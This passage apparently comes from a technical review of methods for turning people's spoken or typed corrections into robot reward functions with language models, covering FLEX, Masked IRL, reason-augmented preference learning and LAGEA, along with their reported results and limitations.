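The team first tested this on a 9-by-9 grid, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards such as a hot stove. They designed seven scenarios that required different combinations of the three edits. The table gives the average reward, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst.

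| Edits needed | FLEX | Only adds features | Lists every feature, then masks | One open request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Generalize and mask | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

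The method with all three edits does best, as expected, because the scenarios were built around those edits. The last column is more informative because there the same language model could make any change in a single reply. The model did well in some scenarios but badly in the simplest one, so dividing the job into steps made the results more dependable.

In 105 separate trials of each step, the language model made a mistake in 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalizations and 3.8% of masks. If these errors are independent, about 17% of corrections would involve at least one error.

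A second test used a simulated robot arm and five corrections in a row. In one version, the arm carries coffee past a laptop. The user first says "Go near the bowl", then tells the robot not to spill on the laptop, and later to ignore the bowl. At the fourth stage, a phone lies so close to the laptop that the arm avoids both, and the user is satisfied. The robot has no feature for the phone, but this only becomes apparent when the laptop disappears. After a further correction, FLEX should broaden "laptop" to "electronics". A good motion can therefore hide a missing feature. This also applies to the user studies of LaTTe and ExTraCT, where people judged one motion at a time.

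FLEX usually reached a high reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Twelve people then typed their own corrections for the simulated arm. Compared with the method that only adds features, they rated FLEX significantly higher on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unwanted changes. Compared with the method that lists everything and then masks, the difference was significant only for understanding intent. Participants worked toward a preference the team had chosen, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The team notes that a language model can rely on common sense for preferences like this, but not for personal or unusual ones.

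All these tests used GPT-4o, so the error rates, like OVITA's success rate, describe a language model from 2024. FLEX's design also limits it. The environment supplied a list of properties for each object ("metal", "electronic"), so FLEX can handle a mug it has never seen if the mug's properties are listed. The prompts asked mainly for features that depend on where the robot is relative to objects, so a request for a smoother motion may not produce a useful feature.

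In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to mark which of the 19 numbers describing the robot and the scene matter for a command. A network with a frozen T5 encoder learned the reward from demonstrations. During training, they randomly changed the numbers marked as irrelevant and penalized the network if its reward changed too. The network then needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one trained without these marks. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked poorly, because the network lost information it needed whenever GPT-4o marked one wrongly. A second language model, GPT-5, completed commands such as "Stay away" by comparing the person's demonstration with the shortest path, and found the right meaning 76.4% of the time.

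### What a learned space may still offer

Researchers haven't given up on learning directions from language. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, from March 2026, collects preference comparisons together with a reason, such as "completes the task faster". A frozen T5 encoder turns the reason into a direction ψ, and the method splits each motion's embedding φ into a part along that direction and a remainder:

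φ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ + remainder

The first part has to explain why the person preferred one motion. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the remainders of both motions toward equal reward, so that the network can't attribute the preference to anything else. This addresses a weakness of plain comparisons, which don't show which difference decided the person's choice.

In one test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. For each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, so a network could learn the colour instead of the size. When the team swapped the colours, the network trained without reasons predicted the right choice 60% of the time for picking up a cube and 82% for placing one. The network trained with reasons was right 82% and 94% of the time. On a task not used in training, accuracy was 55% without reasons and 66% with them.

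Training with 16 different wordings of the reason raised the picking result further, to 87%. This suggests that varied phrasing doesn't harm training, but the finished reward uses only a description of the task, so the network never had to interpret a new reason. All the tests were simulated, and a program supplied the reasons.

Speed is one possible advantage of a learned space. Once the encoders have embedded the available motions, a new command requires one pass through the text encoder and a dot product with each motion's embedding, which should take a fraction of a second. Yang and colleagues didn't publish a time, though, and a learned model isn't necessarily fast. LaTTe took eight times as long as ExTraCT, perhaps because its decoder generates the path one waypoint at a time.

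A learned space could also represent properties that are easy to see but hard to define. OVITA needs an object's name and position, and FLEX needs a formula, but an encoder could learn what "less hesitant" means just from people's judgments of which of two motions looks less hesitant. So far this advantage is theoretical, because Yang and colleagues labeled their pairs with hand-written features, and a language model could have written code for each feature.

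The third possible advantage is a differentiable score. If the reward is a neural network, an algorithm can calculate how a small change in each input would raise or lower the reward, and use this to improve a motion step by step instead of choosing from a fixed set. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write a differentiable reward, the share of programs that ran fell from 89.8% to 42.9%. But the encoder of Yang and colleagues takes camera images as input, so the calculation shows which pixels should change. To work out how the arm should move, the algorithm would also need a model of how each movement changes the image.

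A learned score can still guide a robot that learns by trial and error, because this kind of learning doesn't require derivatives of the reward. In *LAGEA*, Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) had a small vision-language model describe what went wrong in each attempt. They trained a shared space for these descriptions and camera images, and rewarded the robot when its next image moved closer to the description and to the goal. With randomly placed goals, the average success rate over ten simulated tasks was 70.4%, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier method. The descriptions are a model's accounts of failures, not comparative commands, but the work shows that a learned space can turn one sentence into a reward signal at every step.

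The method worked best when the descriptions followed a fixed format. On six tasks, the average success rate was 98.9% with the format and 78.9% with free text, mostly because success at pressing a button fell from 93% to 10%. People correcting a robot don't follow a format. A learned space that depends on one would need their sentences translated into it first, which a language model could do.
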